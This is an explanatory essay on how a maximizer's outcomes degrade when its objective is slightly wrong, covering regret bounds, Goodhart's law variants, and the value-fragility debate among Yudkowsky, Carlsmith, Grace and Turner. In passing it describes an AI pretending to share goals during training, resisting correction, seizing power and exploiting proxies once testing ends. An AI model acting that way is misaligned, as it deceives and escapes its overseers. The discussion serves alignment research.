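# How a utility maximizer's behaviour should change when its objective is slightly wrong

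## What counts as a small error and what can change because of it

A utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a number to every available outcome and brings about the outcome with the highest number. Economists and philosophers use the idea as a model of rational choice. AI safety researchers use it to think about what a very capable machine would do with whatever objective its designers gave it. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they write something close, or train a system until its objective looks close. The machine then maximizes that approximate objective.

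People disagree about how much harm a small error in a maximizer's objective does. On one view, human values are fragile, and strongly optimizing a slightly wrong version of them destroys most of what people care about. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives an extreme example in which putting a minus sign in front of the objective, about the smallest edit possible, produces the worst outcome available. According to the same note, small changes usually have small effects. Both statements can be true because "small" and "effect" each have several meanings. The dispute also bears on the claim that a language model trained to show a stable character, and not to maximize a stated score, gets only a little worse when its training is a little off. To judge that claim, we need to know what a maximizer would have done with a comparable error.

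### A dinner with four options

Suppose a household asks a program to choose one of four dishes for a dinner guest with a peanut allergy. The true utility, U, scores each dish as the household intends. The program uses a proxy, V, which differs somewhat from U. Here are two possible proxies.

| Dish | True utility U | Proxy A: slightly off | Proxy B: allergy missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
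| Vegetable pasta | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Frozen pizza | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peanut noodles | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The four dishes make up the feasible set, which is everything the program can bring about. The discrepancy at a dish is V minus U. Regret is the best achievable U minus the U achieved. With proxy A, the program serves the pasta, and the regret is 0.02. With proxy B, it serves the noodles, and the regret is 0.90, the largest possible with these four dishes.

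Regret compares the result with the best possible one, but the result can also sensibly be compared with the state before anyone optimized. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth calls the first measure ideal proxy loss and the second actual proxy loss. Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with U = x + y and limited resources, so that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each good and a U of 6.64. An agent that maximizes x alone ends with x near 4.25, y at zero and a U of 4.25. Regret is about 2.4 wherever the world started, but U rises by 0.25 if the world started with 2 of each good and falls by 1.75 if it started with 3 of each. Regret alone therefore doesn't show whether optimizing the proxy was better than doing nothing.

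### Putting both functions on one scale

The dinner table relies on an unstated assumption that a point of V is worth the same as a point of U. Preferences alone don't determine whether that is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Subtracting the first set from the second gives "errors" ranging from 1 to 4, even though the preferences are identical.

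It is a worse mistake to assume that two objectives lead to similar behaviour because their values are close. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that for any objective R that is not constant, εR and −εR can be made arbitrarily close by choosing a small enough positive ε, yet they rank everything in opposite order. In the household example, U/1000 and −U/1000 differ by at most 0.0018 for any dish, but a maximizer of −U/1000 serves the noodles, which U ranks lowest.

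The usual remedy is to shift and stretch each function until its worst feasible value is 0 and its best is 1. This convention makes every other mistake look smaller when one of the options is terrible. Serving pasta in place of curry loses 0.02 out of a range of 0.90, or about 2%. If the noodles are taken off the menu, the range shrinks to 0.40 and the same swap loses 5%. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in one of its models by letting 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best imaginable outcomes, whether or not anyone can reach them. Somebody then has to decide what is imaginable.

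### Five senses of "small"

The strictest sense of a small error limits the difference between V and the true objective at every outcome. This limit is called the uniform error, and for proxy A it is 0.02. A full maximizer can lose at most twice the uniform error, because at worst V underrates the best dish and overrates the chosen one, each by the full amount.

Checking every outcome is rarely practical, so people test a sample and report the average error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives a similar measure that ignores scale, for reward functions, which are objectives that score an agent's behaviour step by step. The method removes bonus terms that don't affect the ranking of behaviours, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions over a chosen sampling distribution. Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives about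 0.71, and perfect opposition gives 1. The sampling distribution is the weak point. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a positive correlation over some reference distribution does not show that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. The maximizer seeks the outcome that scores highest on V, even if the tester's sample would rarely have included it.

An error can also be large but rare. Proxy B is wrong about one dish in four. On a menu of a thousand dishes, the same mistake would affect 0.1% of the options, with an average error below 0.001, and the regret would still be 0.90. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings. Their agent gives three settings the same values as the humans do, but it gives the fourth, a collision, a value of 1.0 where the humans give it 0.0. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings,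 so with ten switches one misjudged collision would be one setting in 1,024.

In the fourth sense, an error is small when the angle between the intended objective and the programmed one is small. Suppose the household weighs taste and cheapness equally and the program gives cheapness only 0.8 of the weight of taste. Drawn as arrows, the two pairs of weights are about six degrees apart. Stretching an arrow does not change the angle, so this measure avoids the problem of scale. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents that learn from reward. They represent each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, and they treat the objective as an arrow in the same space. After they discard the part of the arrow that no policy can affect, the angle is zero exactly when two objectives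 rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds for a family of distances that includes this angle. The bounds apply to the most U an agent could lose by moving from any policy to one that V rates at least as highly. As a share of U's range, that loss lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so a small enough distance guarantees a small loss. But the constants depend on the environment, and they can be large. If the true scores on the thousand-dish menu have a standard deviation of about 0.25, overrating the noodles by 0.95 tilts the objective by roughly seven degrees. With a million dishes, the same error tilts it by only a fifth of a degree, and the guest still gets peanuts. Whether an angle is small enough to be reassuring therefore depends on how many things the maximizer can do.

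The looser measures are still useful. In small random environments, across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, Skalse and colleagues found that the 2020 distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for a comparable distance from their own family. An average-based distance is therefore fairly informative about typical cases, but they also prove that it gives no upper bound on regret as a share of U's range.

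Finally, an error can be small in how much it changes the formula. It may leave out one valued feature or give it the wrong weight. Neth also mentions proxies that track a different feature that only correlates with the valued one. The size of the change doesn't reliably predict the damage. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, overweighting happiness by 10% lowers U by about 0.003, while dropping beauty lowers it by 2.4. Proxy B omits only the allergy term, and that omission would change nothing if no guest were allergic.

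### Changed behaviour and lost utility

Proxy A changes the whole dinner but barely lowers its value to the household. Curry and pasta are only 0.02 apart, so any uniform error above 0.01 can swap them. The uniform error would have to reach 0.20 for the frozen pizza to be served. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch which one the agent chooses. The best attainable value, however, moves by at most the change in reward times 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. With γ at 0.99, that multiplier is 100, so the change in value may not be small.

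Whether behaviour visibly changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the error is harmful. A program that scores the noodles at 0.89 serves curry, just as a perfect program would, and nobody watching it could tell that it would serve peanuts if that score were 0.02 higher.

Graceful degradation means that behaviour worsens in proportion to the error, and only in or near the part of behaviour the error concerns. In a wholesale flip, a small error causes a large change that reaches behaviour the error did not concern. The switch from curry to pasta is abrupt, but it is not a wholesale flip because only the choice of dish changes. It would be one if the program also handled the shopping and the seating, and one wrong score for one dish rearranged both.

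### Loss against error, and loss against pressure

Researchers can test how much harm an imperfect proxy does by making the proxy progressively worse while holding the strength of optimization fixed, or by optimizing the same proxy harder and harder. The harm need not grow in the same way in both experiments, but a result about one is often quoted as if it were about the other.

The second experiment needs a measure of optimization pressure, which is how strongly the process concentrates on outcomes with high V. One such measure is the number of candidates from which an agent picks the best. Under the general definition that Cross and colleagues use, zero pressure leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, more pressure never lowers the expected V, and in the limit all the probability is on outcomes at or near the maximum of V. One process that fits this definition multiplies each option's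 starting probability by e^(kV), where k is the pressure, and rescales the results to sum to one. The scale of V matters again here, since doubling V has the same effect as doubling k. Suppose that before any optimization the household eats curry and pasta 25% of the time each, pizza 49% of the time and peanut noodles 1%. The expected true utility is then as follows.

| Pressure k | Expected U with proxy A | Expected U with proxy B |
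|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Up to a pressure of 10, the two proxies look about equally good because both steer the household away from pizza. After that, proxy B shows overoptimization, meaning that further gains in V lower U. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, "Goldilocks' Law", for proxies that carry a fixed number of bits of information about the true objective. For any number of bits, however small, some proxy improves on the present level of performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. Capability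 differs somewhat from pressure, though, since a more capable agent may also have more dishes to choose from.

With the pressure held fixed, we can vary the error by raising only the noodles' score from its correct value of 0 to 0.95. A full maximizer shows no regret until the score passes 0.90, and then loses everything at once. At a pressure of 10, the same change lowers expected U smoothly from 0.88 to 0.85. So the shape of the curve against error depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Karwowski and colleagues varied both error and pressure. They blended a true reward with an unrelated one to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, and trained on each at a range of pressures. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. In most of the others it kept rising or levelled off, and nearer proxies were less prone to the drop.

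Loss and true utility follow five recurring patterns in the theory and the experiments. Loss can be proportional to the error, as in the upper limit of twice the uniform error. It can grow faster than proportionally, so that slight errors cause very little loss. In Neth's example, doubling the overweighting of happiness from 10% to 20% raises the loss almost fourfold, from 0.003 to 0.012. Loss can also stay at zero until the error reaches some threshold and then jump, which is common when the agent chooses among separate options. True utility can rise and then fall as optimization pressure increases. It can also collapse to the worst feasible value or close to it. Under Proxy B, this collapse happens gradually as the pressure increases, or in a single step when a full maximizer's score for the noodles passes 0.90.

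## The verbal arguments for ruin from small errors, and the objections to them

The household's program serves peanuts because its objective lacks one term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a similar omission could lead to the loss of everything people care about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. Many people who believe that a maximizer's objective has to be exactly right got the idea from that essay or from a later argument called Goodhart's curse.

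### A single missing value

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. An agent that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last case is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He does not claim that every omission would be this harmful.

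By Yudkowsky's own account, the full case draws on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, and the essay mostly delivers the conclusion. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some components of human value are indispensable. A future without one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the others.
2. Valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts to produce them.
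3. A maximizer whose objective lacks an indispensable component has no motive to produce it, or to correct the omission.
4. Such a maximizer controls the future.

Therefore the future is worth almost nothing, even though the maximizer's objective contains nearly all of human value.

The conclusion follows, but only for an objective that omits something indispensable. In Neth's world, ignoring beauty lost only part of the value, because happiness and beauty were added together. If they were multiplied, ignoring beauty would leave no value. Even then, a wrong weight would do little harm. An agent that maximized x^1.1 · y instead of x · y would lose less than a tenth of 1% of the value.

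Yudkowsky has also claimed, more broadly, that if someone starts to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what the AI creates "falls off rapidly" (quoted in *An even deeper atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith). That would cover small changes of every kind, but the examples of missing values don't establish it.

One objection to the boredom example is that any capable agent has to explore, so it will seek novelty whether or not its designers asked for it. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent explores only as much as helps it achieve its goal, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Another objection is that the maximizer could leave alone the things it doesn't value. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests a reason it might not, which is that a world that is decent for people uses up resources that could be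 better used for most other goals. Stuart Russell has similarly remarked that optimizers often push the variables their objective leaves out to extreme values. Turner's answer assumes that more resources always help the maximizer achieve its goal.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's other argument applies even when the objective leaves nothing out. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, begins with auctions. If every bidder makes an unbiased guess at what an item is worth and bids that amount, the winner probably guessed too high. An agent that estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action's value for the same reason. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

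In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of $2. Five other actions would lose $20 each, and the agent's estimates of those have a standard error of $100. The estimates are all unbiased, yet the agent will choose a losing action about nine times in ten. If there were only one losing action, the agent would choose it a little over a third of the time, so the problem gets worse as the agent considers more options that it estimates poorly.

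Goodhart's curse applies this to the objective itself:

1. V overstates U at some outcomes, even if its errors average out to zero.
2. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest V, and an outcome can score highly either because U is high or because V overstates it.
3. A more powerful maximizer searches more outcomes, including some where V overstates U by more than the designers ever saw.
4. Among the outcomes with the very highest V, overstatement matters more than true merit.

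Therefore a powerful enough maximizer brings about an outcome whose value under V is far above its true utility, which may be very low.

The claim about the very highest scores is the weak step. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and it gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. Suppose U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, meaning they follow the two-variable version of the bell curve. The option with the highest V will then usually have a lower U than its V suggests, but choosing it is still the best way to get a high U.

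Arbital contrasts this with a machine that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness and ends up making molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. A machine that maximized true happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10^−30 of the number possible. Here V has a modest peak where U is highest and a vastly higher peak where U is close to zero. The curse seems to need something like this second peak, so whether it applies depends on the particular proxy.

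An obvious remedy is to have the machine treat V as an uncertain estimate of U and keep learning. Arbital's reply is that the designers must still define what the machine is supposed to learn about, and that definition may contain an error too. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains most want. While the machine has little data about brains, it treats people's protests as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain, concludes that brains most want heroin, and no longer learns anything from the protests. Because the machine behaves well while it is uncertain, its early behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

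None of this can do much damage if the uniform error is small. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accordingly describes Goodhart problems as failures of generalization rather than approximation.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's curse covers several kinds of failure, some far more harmful than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

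In the regressional case, V is U plus random noise, so selecting for a high V partly selects for noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height will find that their ability is less exceptional than their height. If U and the noise are independent normal variables with equal variance, the chosen option's U is on average half as far above the mean as its V, so the shortfall grows in proportion to V. But if height is all the coach knows about the players, the tallest is still the best choice, and choosing from more candidates keeps raising expected U. Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign of the four cases and the hardest to avoid. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law.

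Extremal failures are more dangerous. The proxy tracks U over the ordinary range, but optimization pushes the outcome outside that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example. U and V are correlated normal variables, but points beyond a fixed distance from the centre are impossible. An agent draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest V. More draws improve both U and V at first, but with enough draws the agent gets close to the point with the highest possible V, where U is only average.

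So true utility, U, rises and then falls back to about where it began. The fall can take an enormous number of draws. If the correlation is 0.9 and the boundary is five standard deviations out, U peaks at about 3 standard deviations above its mean after some ten thousand draws, and drops below 1 only after more than 10^20. An agent that could work out directly how to raise V, without waiting for lucky draws, might cause that drop much sooner.

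Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why a proxy might fail at the extremes. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a curved relationship, in which case the error grows gradually as the outcome moves away from familiar cases. Or the relationship may change at some boundary, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it, and the loss can then be sudden. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that weak optimization may give no sign that such a boundary is near.

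Causal failures occur when an agent raises V in a way that doesn't raise U, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. In the simplest version, U stays the same, and the loss is the missed improvement plus any resources used. An intervention can also spoil the relationship it relies on, as when somebody builds so many windmills in a windy place that the wind slows down. In such cases a moderate intervention can work better than an extreme one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of learned objectives, predicts that causal failures will look much like regressional ones in its measurements.

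In an adversarial failure, another agent finds out what the proxy is and exploits it. For instance, aspiring players might lie about their height. The loss depends on what the other agent wants, so it could be anything up to the worst feasible outcome. The failure may also stay hidden for a long time because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over. They add that a search through a rich enough set of options is bound to include some that carry out adversarial strategies, even with no outsider involved. The 2022 study was not expected to capture this mechanism, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so it advises caution about extrapolating its results.

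Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional failures to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed roughly by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If they are right, experiments with weak optimizers will mostly find the milder failures. A prediction of ruin needs evidence of an extremal or adversarial failure, or of a causal one with serious side effects. The fact that every imperfect proxy misleads a little establishes only the regressional case, in which maximizing V as hard as possible is still the right thing to do.

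### Carlsmith on slightly different values

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, tries to state the thesis precisely. It concerns two agents whose values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them. Value fragility is the claim that if someone optimizes the future very intensely for one agent's values, we should by default expect the other agent to find that future quite low in value. Whether two people whose values start out slightly different would agree after reflection is a separate question.

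The best formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found appears in the earlier essay and relies on the extremal mechanism. The proxy V and the true utility U are correlated within a limited set of outcomes, but extreme optimization searches a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down. The fact that an outcome has the highest possible V is then no evidence about its U, so we should expect the U of an outcome picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people, so the result is ruin. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

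Some values are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would get what it wants in a world run by a paperclip maximizer, though a world with only one paperclip would be terrible by the maximizer's standards. People who care mainly about preventing suffering lose little if the universe fills up with paperclips, since almost any random outcome gives them most of what they want. A maximizer that also cares a little about another party might do enough for that party if its values take few resources to satisfy, but not if they demand a great deal. These cases show that maximization alone doesn't make small differences ruinous. They don't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about human values, which seem to require rather specific things.

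Carlsmith also worries that paperclips are a misleading example, because a paperclip maximizer's values are more than slightly wrong. Even a mild preference for paperclips produces little that people want. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize, and in what situations, before it acted very differently from one with the right concepts. Similar values tend to lead to similar actions, and it probably takes fairly extreme optimization to make the actions very different, though Carlsmith leaves open how extreme.

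Carlsmith also worries that the argument applies too widely. It sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ, so it seems to apply between people as well. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky's examples imply that these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the universe. In the extreme case, a person couldn't even trust the slightly different person they will be after reading a book. One could answer that people would converge on much the same values if they thought long enough, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended.

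More recently, Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants the fragility claim for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes extremely hard, but he thinks developers can avoid building such AIs. An AI that refuses certain actions because of what those actions are, much as an honest person refuses to lie, need not share our exact view of the ideal future. It only has to refuse in the dangerous situations it meets. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough to use even though specially designed pictures can fool it. He admits that if the AI is also pursuing some long-term goal, it may look for harmful routes that its refusals don't cover. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might still seize power by honest means.

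### Two objections from learning and from love

The researcher Katja Grace questions how fragile human values are. The usual examples involve a person who writes down a definition of value and forgets something like consciousness, which Grace compares to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern machine learning system learns from examples instead, and although its idea of a face is imperfect, most of what it counts as a face looks very much like one. Errors in values learned this way might be much less destructive. We might even recognize the resulting future as a utopia, though not the best one.

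Grace also doubts that a single AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If AI gradually becomes a larger part of the world, people can keep modifying it and building new systems. The outcome then depends on how strongly the errors affect events and how quickly people can correct them. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that don't quite match human values, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. Grace finds that alarming too, but sees no obvious reason why imperfect AI must be worse.

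One weakness of the face comparison is that recognizing faces is a different task from producing the most face-like thing possible. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns. Wentworth adds that two outcomes can be close together in a network's internal representation but very different by human standards, and that we have no reliable way to check. Another reply is that an AI could pretend to share our goals during training while having values that are not even roughly right. These replies weaken Grace's optimism about learned values, but they do less to weaken the point about correction, except where the AI resists being corrected.

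Turner, reviewing the debate that followed, thought that people were arguing about different claims. In his view, fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the starting conditions change in a particular way, given how events then unfold. One such change is to a maximizer's utility function, and another is to the data from which a system learns. An optimizer that stops at "good enough" may also turn the same flawed objective into a very different future than a maximizer would. Two people who agree completely about how wrong an objective is will therefore disagree about fragility if one expects a single AI to take over quickly, which makes value seem fragile, and the other expects many AIs under continuing human control.

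Turner's own objection to Goodhart's curse uses the example of his brother, who cares about him, though presumably imperfectly. Turner expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain plenty that Turner values. Either his brother's care is perfect in some relevant sense, or Turner is wrong about his brother, or imperfect motives don't always lead to ruin. Turner favours the last explanation. He grants that somebody who rated a vast number of plans and took the top one would probably get a bad plan. But people know this, and a sensible person who wants to help a brother doesn't choose that way. Turner also considers the reply that evolution made people care about their relatives. He answers that this explains where the caring came from, but not why it persists in a world so unlike the ancestral one.

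Turner later called his presentation somewhat confused, and critics have found several gaps in it. Introspection is poor evidence about what a vastly more powerful version of oneself would do, and people with great power have often imposed misguided ideas of the good on others. The motive "help my brother get what he wants" may also be exactly right, even when beliefs about what he wants are wrong. In that case learning can reduce the mistakes, and the example is weak evidence about an agent with a mistaken final goal.

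The reply most relevant to the size of the error is that all humans are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. On this view, Turner's brother is safe because his values are extremely close to Turner's, while an AI's objective might be nowhere near ours. One critic said that if we could specify an objective that close to human values, we should use it at once, but that at present we can't specify one whose correlation with human utility is even 0.5. That may be true, though the critic offered no measurement. But anyone who makes this reply no longer claims that *any* small error is ruinous, only that tiny errors are tolerable and ours will be large.

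### Which errors, how much pressure, and how likely

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "small". Yudkowsky's missing values are small changes to a formula. Goodhart's curse requires an error that is large somewhere, even if it is rare or averages out to zero. Grace has in mind a learned objective that is roughly right in most cases. Such an objective could easily have a large error in some rare case, so Grace could be right about the typical case and Yudkowsky about the maximum.

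The arguments are just as vague about how much optimization pressure leads to ruin. "Extreme" optimization could mean choosing the best of a thousand plans or rearranging a galaxy. In Garrabrant's bounded example, ten thousand draws were about ideal and 10^20 were too many, but a different boundary or correlation would change those numbers.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion to the work of Cross and colleagues, states that their proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist. The proofs don't establish how likely ruin is. Some of the proxies they construct are unnatural, with a thin spike of value at the worst possible outcome, and training might never produce anything like them. A natural way to estimate the odds is to assume that simpler objectives are more likely, but an objective's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it,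 and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low.

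## Worst-case proofs: errors small everywhere and errors that are merely rare

Short proofs can replace the verbal arguments for two kinds of error. A maximizer loses very little if V is nearly right at every outcome, but it can lose everything if V is exactly right at almost every outcome and badly wrong at a few. The proofs assume almost nothing about what people value or how the maximizer works.

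### A small error at every outcome

Suppose V is within ε of U at every feasible outcome. Call the outcome with the highest U "best" and the outcome with the highest V "chosen".

1. U(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − ε, because V overstates U by at most ε.
2. V(chosen) ≥ V(best), because the maximizer takes the highest V it can find.
3. V(best) ≥ U(best) − ε, because V understates U by at most ε.

Chaining the three lines gives U(chosen) ≥ U(best) − 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε.

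The argument doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. A more powerful maximizer searches more of them, as Goodhart's curse supposes, but if the error is at most ε everywhere, the extra search can't find an error larger than ε.

A menu of two dishes is enough to reach the bound. Let a soup be worth 0.70 and a salad 0.50, and let V score both at 0.60, so the uniform error is 0.10. The scores tie, and if the program serves the salad, the regret is 0.20. The regret can be almost as large without a tie. If the salad is worth 0.501 and V scores it at 0.601, the program always serves the salad and the regret is 0.199.

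The loss can be this large only if the errors point in opposite directions. If V overstated every dish by the same 0.10, dinner would not change. The spread between the largest and smallest discrepancies limits the loss, and it is at most 2ε. Often the loss is smaller than the bound. Proxy A, the slightly wrong scores from the dinner example, has a uniform error of 0.02 and so a bound of 0.04, but the household loses only 0.02. For proxy B, which overrates the peanut noodles by 0.95, the bound is 1.90. The household can't lose more than 0.90 anyway, so here the proof gives no protection.

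Much the same reasoning works for an optimizer that is not a full maximizer. If more pressure never lowers expected V, then it can never push expected U more than 2ε below a level already reached. Overoptimization can therefore still happen when the uniform error is small, but only within that limit. With proxy A, expected U fell from 0.89 to 0.88 at high pressure, well inside the limit.

### Repeated decisions

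Many agents act repeatedly and maximize a return, which is the sum of the rewards at each step, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Suppose the programmed reward is within ε of the intended reward for every action in every situation. Then for any one policy, the two returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The earlier proof applies with whole policies as the outcomes and ε/(1 − γ) as the uniform error, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

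Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same limits as a special case of a more general result. The simulation lemma is a standard bound on the error in an agent's estimate of a policy's value when the agent's model of the rewards and of the world is slightly wrong.

If ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, and the largest possible return is 1/0.01 = 100. An error of 0.01 at every step, forever, therefore loses the agent at most 2% of the maximum. Two actions are again enough to reach this limit. If one gives a reward of 0.51 per step, the other gives 0.49, and the agent scores both at 0.50, it may repeat the worse one forever and collect 49 instead of 51. A more patient agent, with a higher γ, can lose more in absolute terms, but its largest possible return grows in the same proportion,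 so the limit is a fraction 2ε of that return for any γ.

That percentage can be misleading if all the available policies are good. If the laziest policy earns 97 and the best earns 99, a loss of 2 cancels everything the agent could have added.

The limit also covers only errors in the reward. Errors in what the agent believes about the world can be far more harmful, because one wrong belief about where an action leads affects every later step. Lobel and Parr give the example of a state with a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent wrongly believes that each step has a small chance of moving it to a state with no reward from then on. If it believes that chance is 1%, it values the good state at about 50. Doubling the error, as before, gives a regret limit of 99.5 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

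*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this limit in reverse to find how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose the designers want a guarantee that no policy beats another by more than 2 points in the agent's model while losing to it by more than 2 points in reality. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of about 16 steps, while the agent in the worked case has a horizon of 100.

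### What closeness everywhere demands of a learned objective

Wentworth's view that Goodhart problems concern generalization, not approximation, follows from the 2ε proof. The proof implies that an agent can lose r only if V is wrong by at least r/2 somewhere in the feasible set. A serious failure therefore requires V to be badly wrong somewhere. One of Wentworth's examples is the British reward for dead snakes, which people earned by farming snakes. The number of dead snakes may have been a reasonable measure of progress while people only hunted wild ones, but once there were snake farms, it had nothing to do with what the British wanted. Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made likewise produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

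Closeness everywhere is enough for safety, but it isn't always necessary. V can be wildly wrong about a bad outcome as long as it doesn't score that outcome above the good ones, as when it scores the peanut noodles at 0.89. A commenter in *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects to requiring a learned objective to be "approximately-correct everywhere", since much depends on how likely extreme errors are compared with extreme true utility. But a designer who doesn't know where the errors are has no obvious alternative to requiring closeness everywhere.

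A bound on the uniform error can be hard to meet even when the average error is small. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 points from a wavy function of one input. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big. If the function had been someone's true utility, a tester who mistook the average error for the uniform error would have promised a regret below 0.006, when the proof guarantees only that regret is at most 0.38.

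With more inputs the problem becomes much worse. Berner and colleagues prove a minimum number of samples that any learning method needs to guarantee a small error at every input. They assume that the target is itself a neural network of known size, that the samples contain no noise, and that the method may choose each new sample based on the previous ones. For a network with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and coefficients no larger than 2, guaranteeing a uniform error of about 0.001 takes at least 10^160 samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A small average error takes far fewer samples, because the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

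Roughly speaking, a network can have a narrow bump almost anywhere, and a method that never samples the bump can't detect it. If we cut each of 15 inputs into ten intervals, we get 10^15 regions to check.

The theorem is about guarantees that must hold for every network of the given size. Other families of functions are easier to learn. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below m. People's values might have similarly helpful structure, but the designers would have to know what it was and build it into the learning method. Without such knowledge, sampling can show that V is close to U on average, but not that it is close everywhere.

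Testing on realistic cases doesn't solve this problem, because optimizing the objective moves the agent towards other kinds of cases, as Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC*. The designers could instead train an agent on V and score its behaviour by U. That takes a lot of compute, and a poor result might come from poor training rather than a poor objective. A good result is also inconclusive, because the agent may have been too weak to find the bad region.

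### Proxies that are wrong only rarely

Cross and colleagues study what can pass a test that limits how often V is wrong. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its objective passes such a test, then release the agent to optimize the world with increasing pressure.

Their broad definition of an optimizer covers both the e^(kV) rule from the dinner example and a rule that jumps to a top-scoring outcome as soon as the pressure rises above zero. It requires every outcome to be possible at the start. As the pressure grows without limit, the probability must gather near the maximum score, and the expected score must approach that maximum. The last two requirements differ only for unbounded targets, where an agent could raise its expected score by betting almost everything on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

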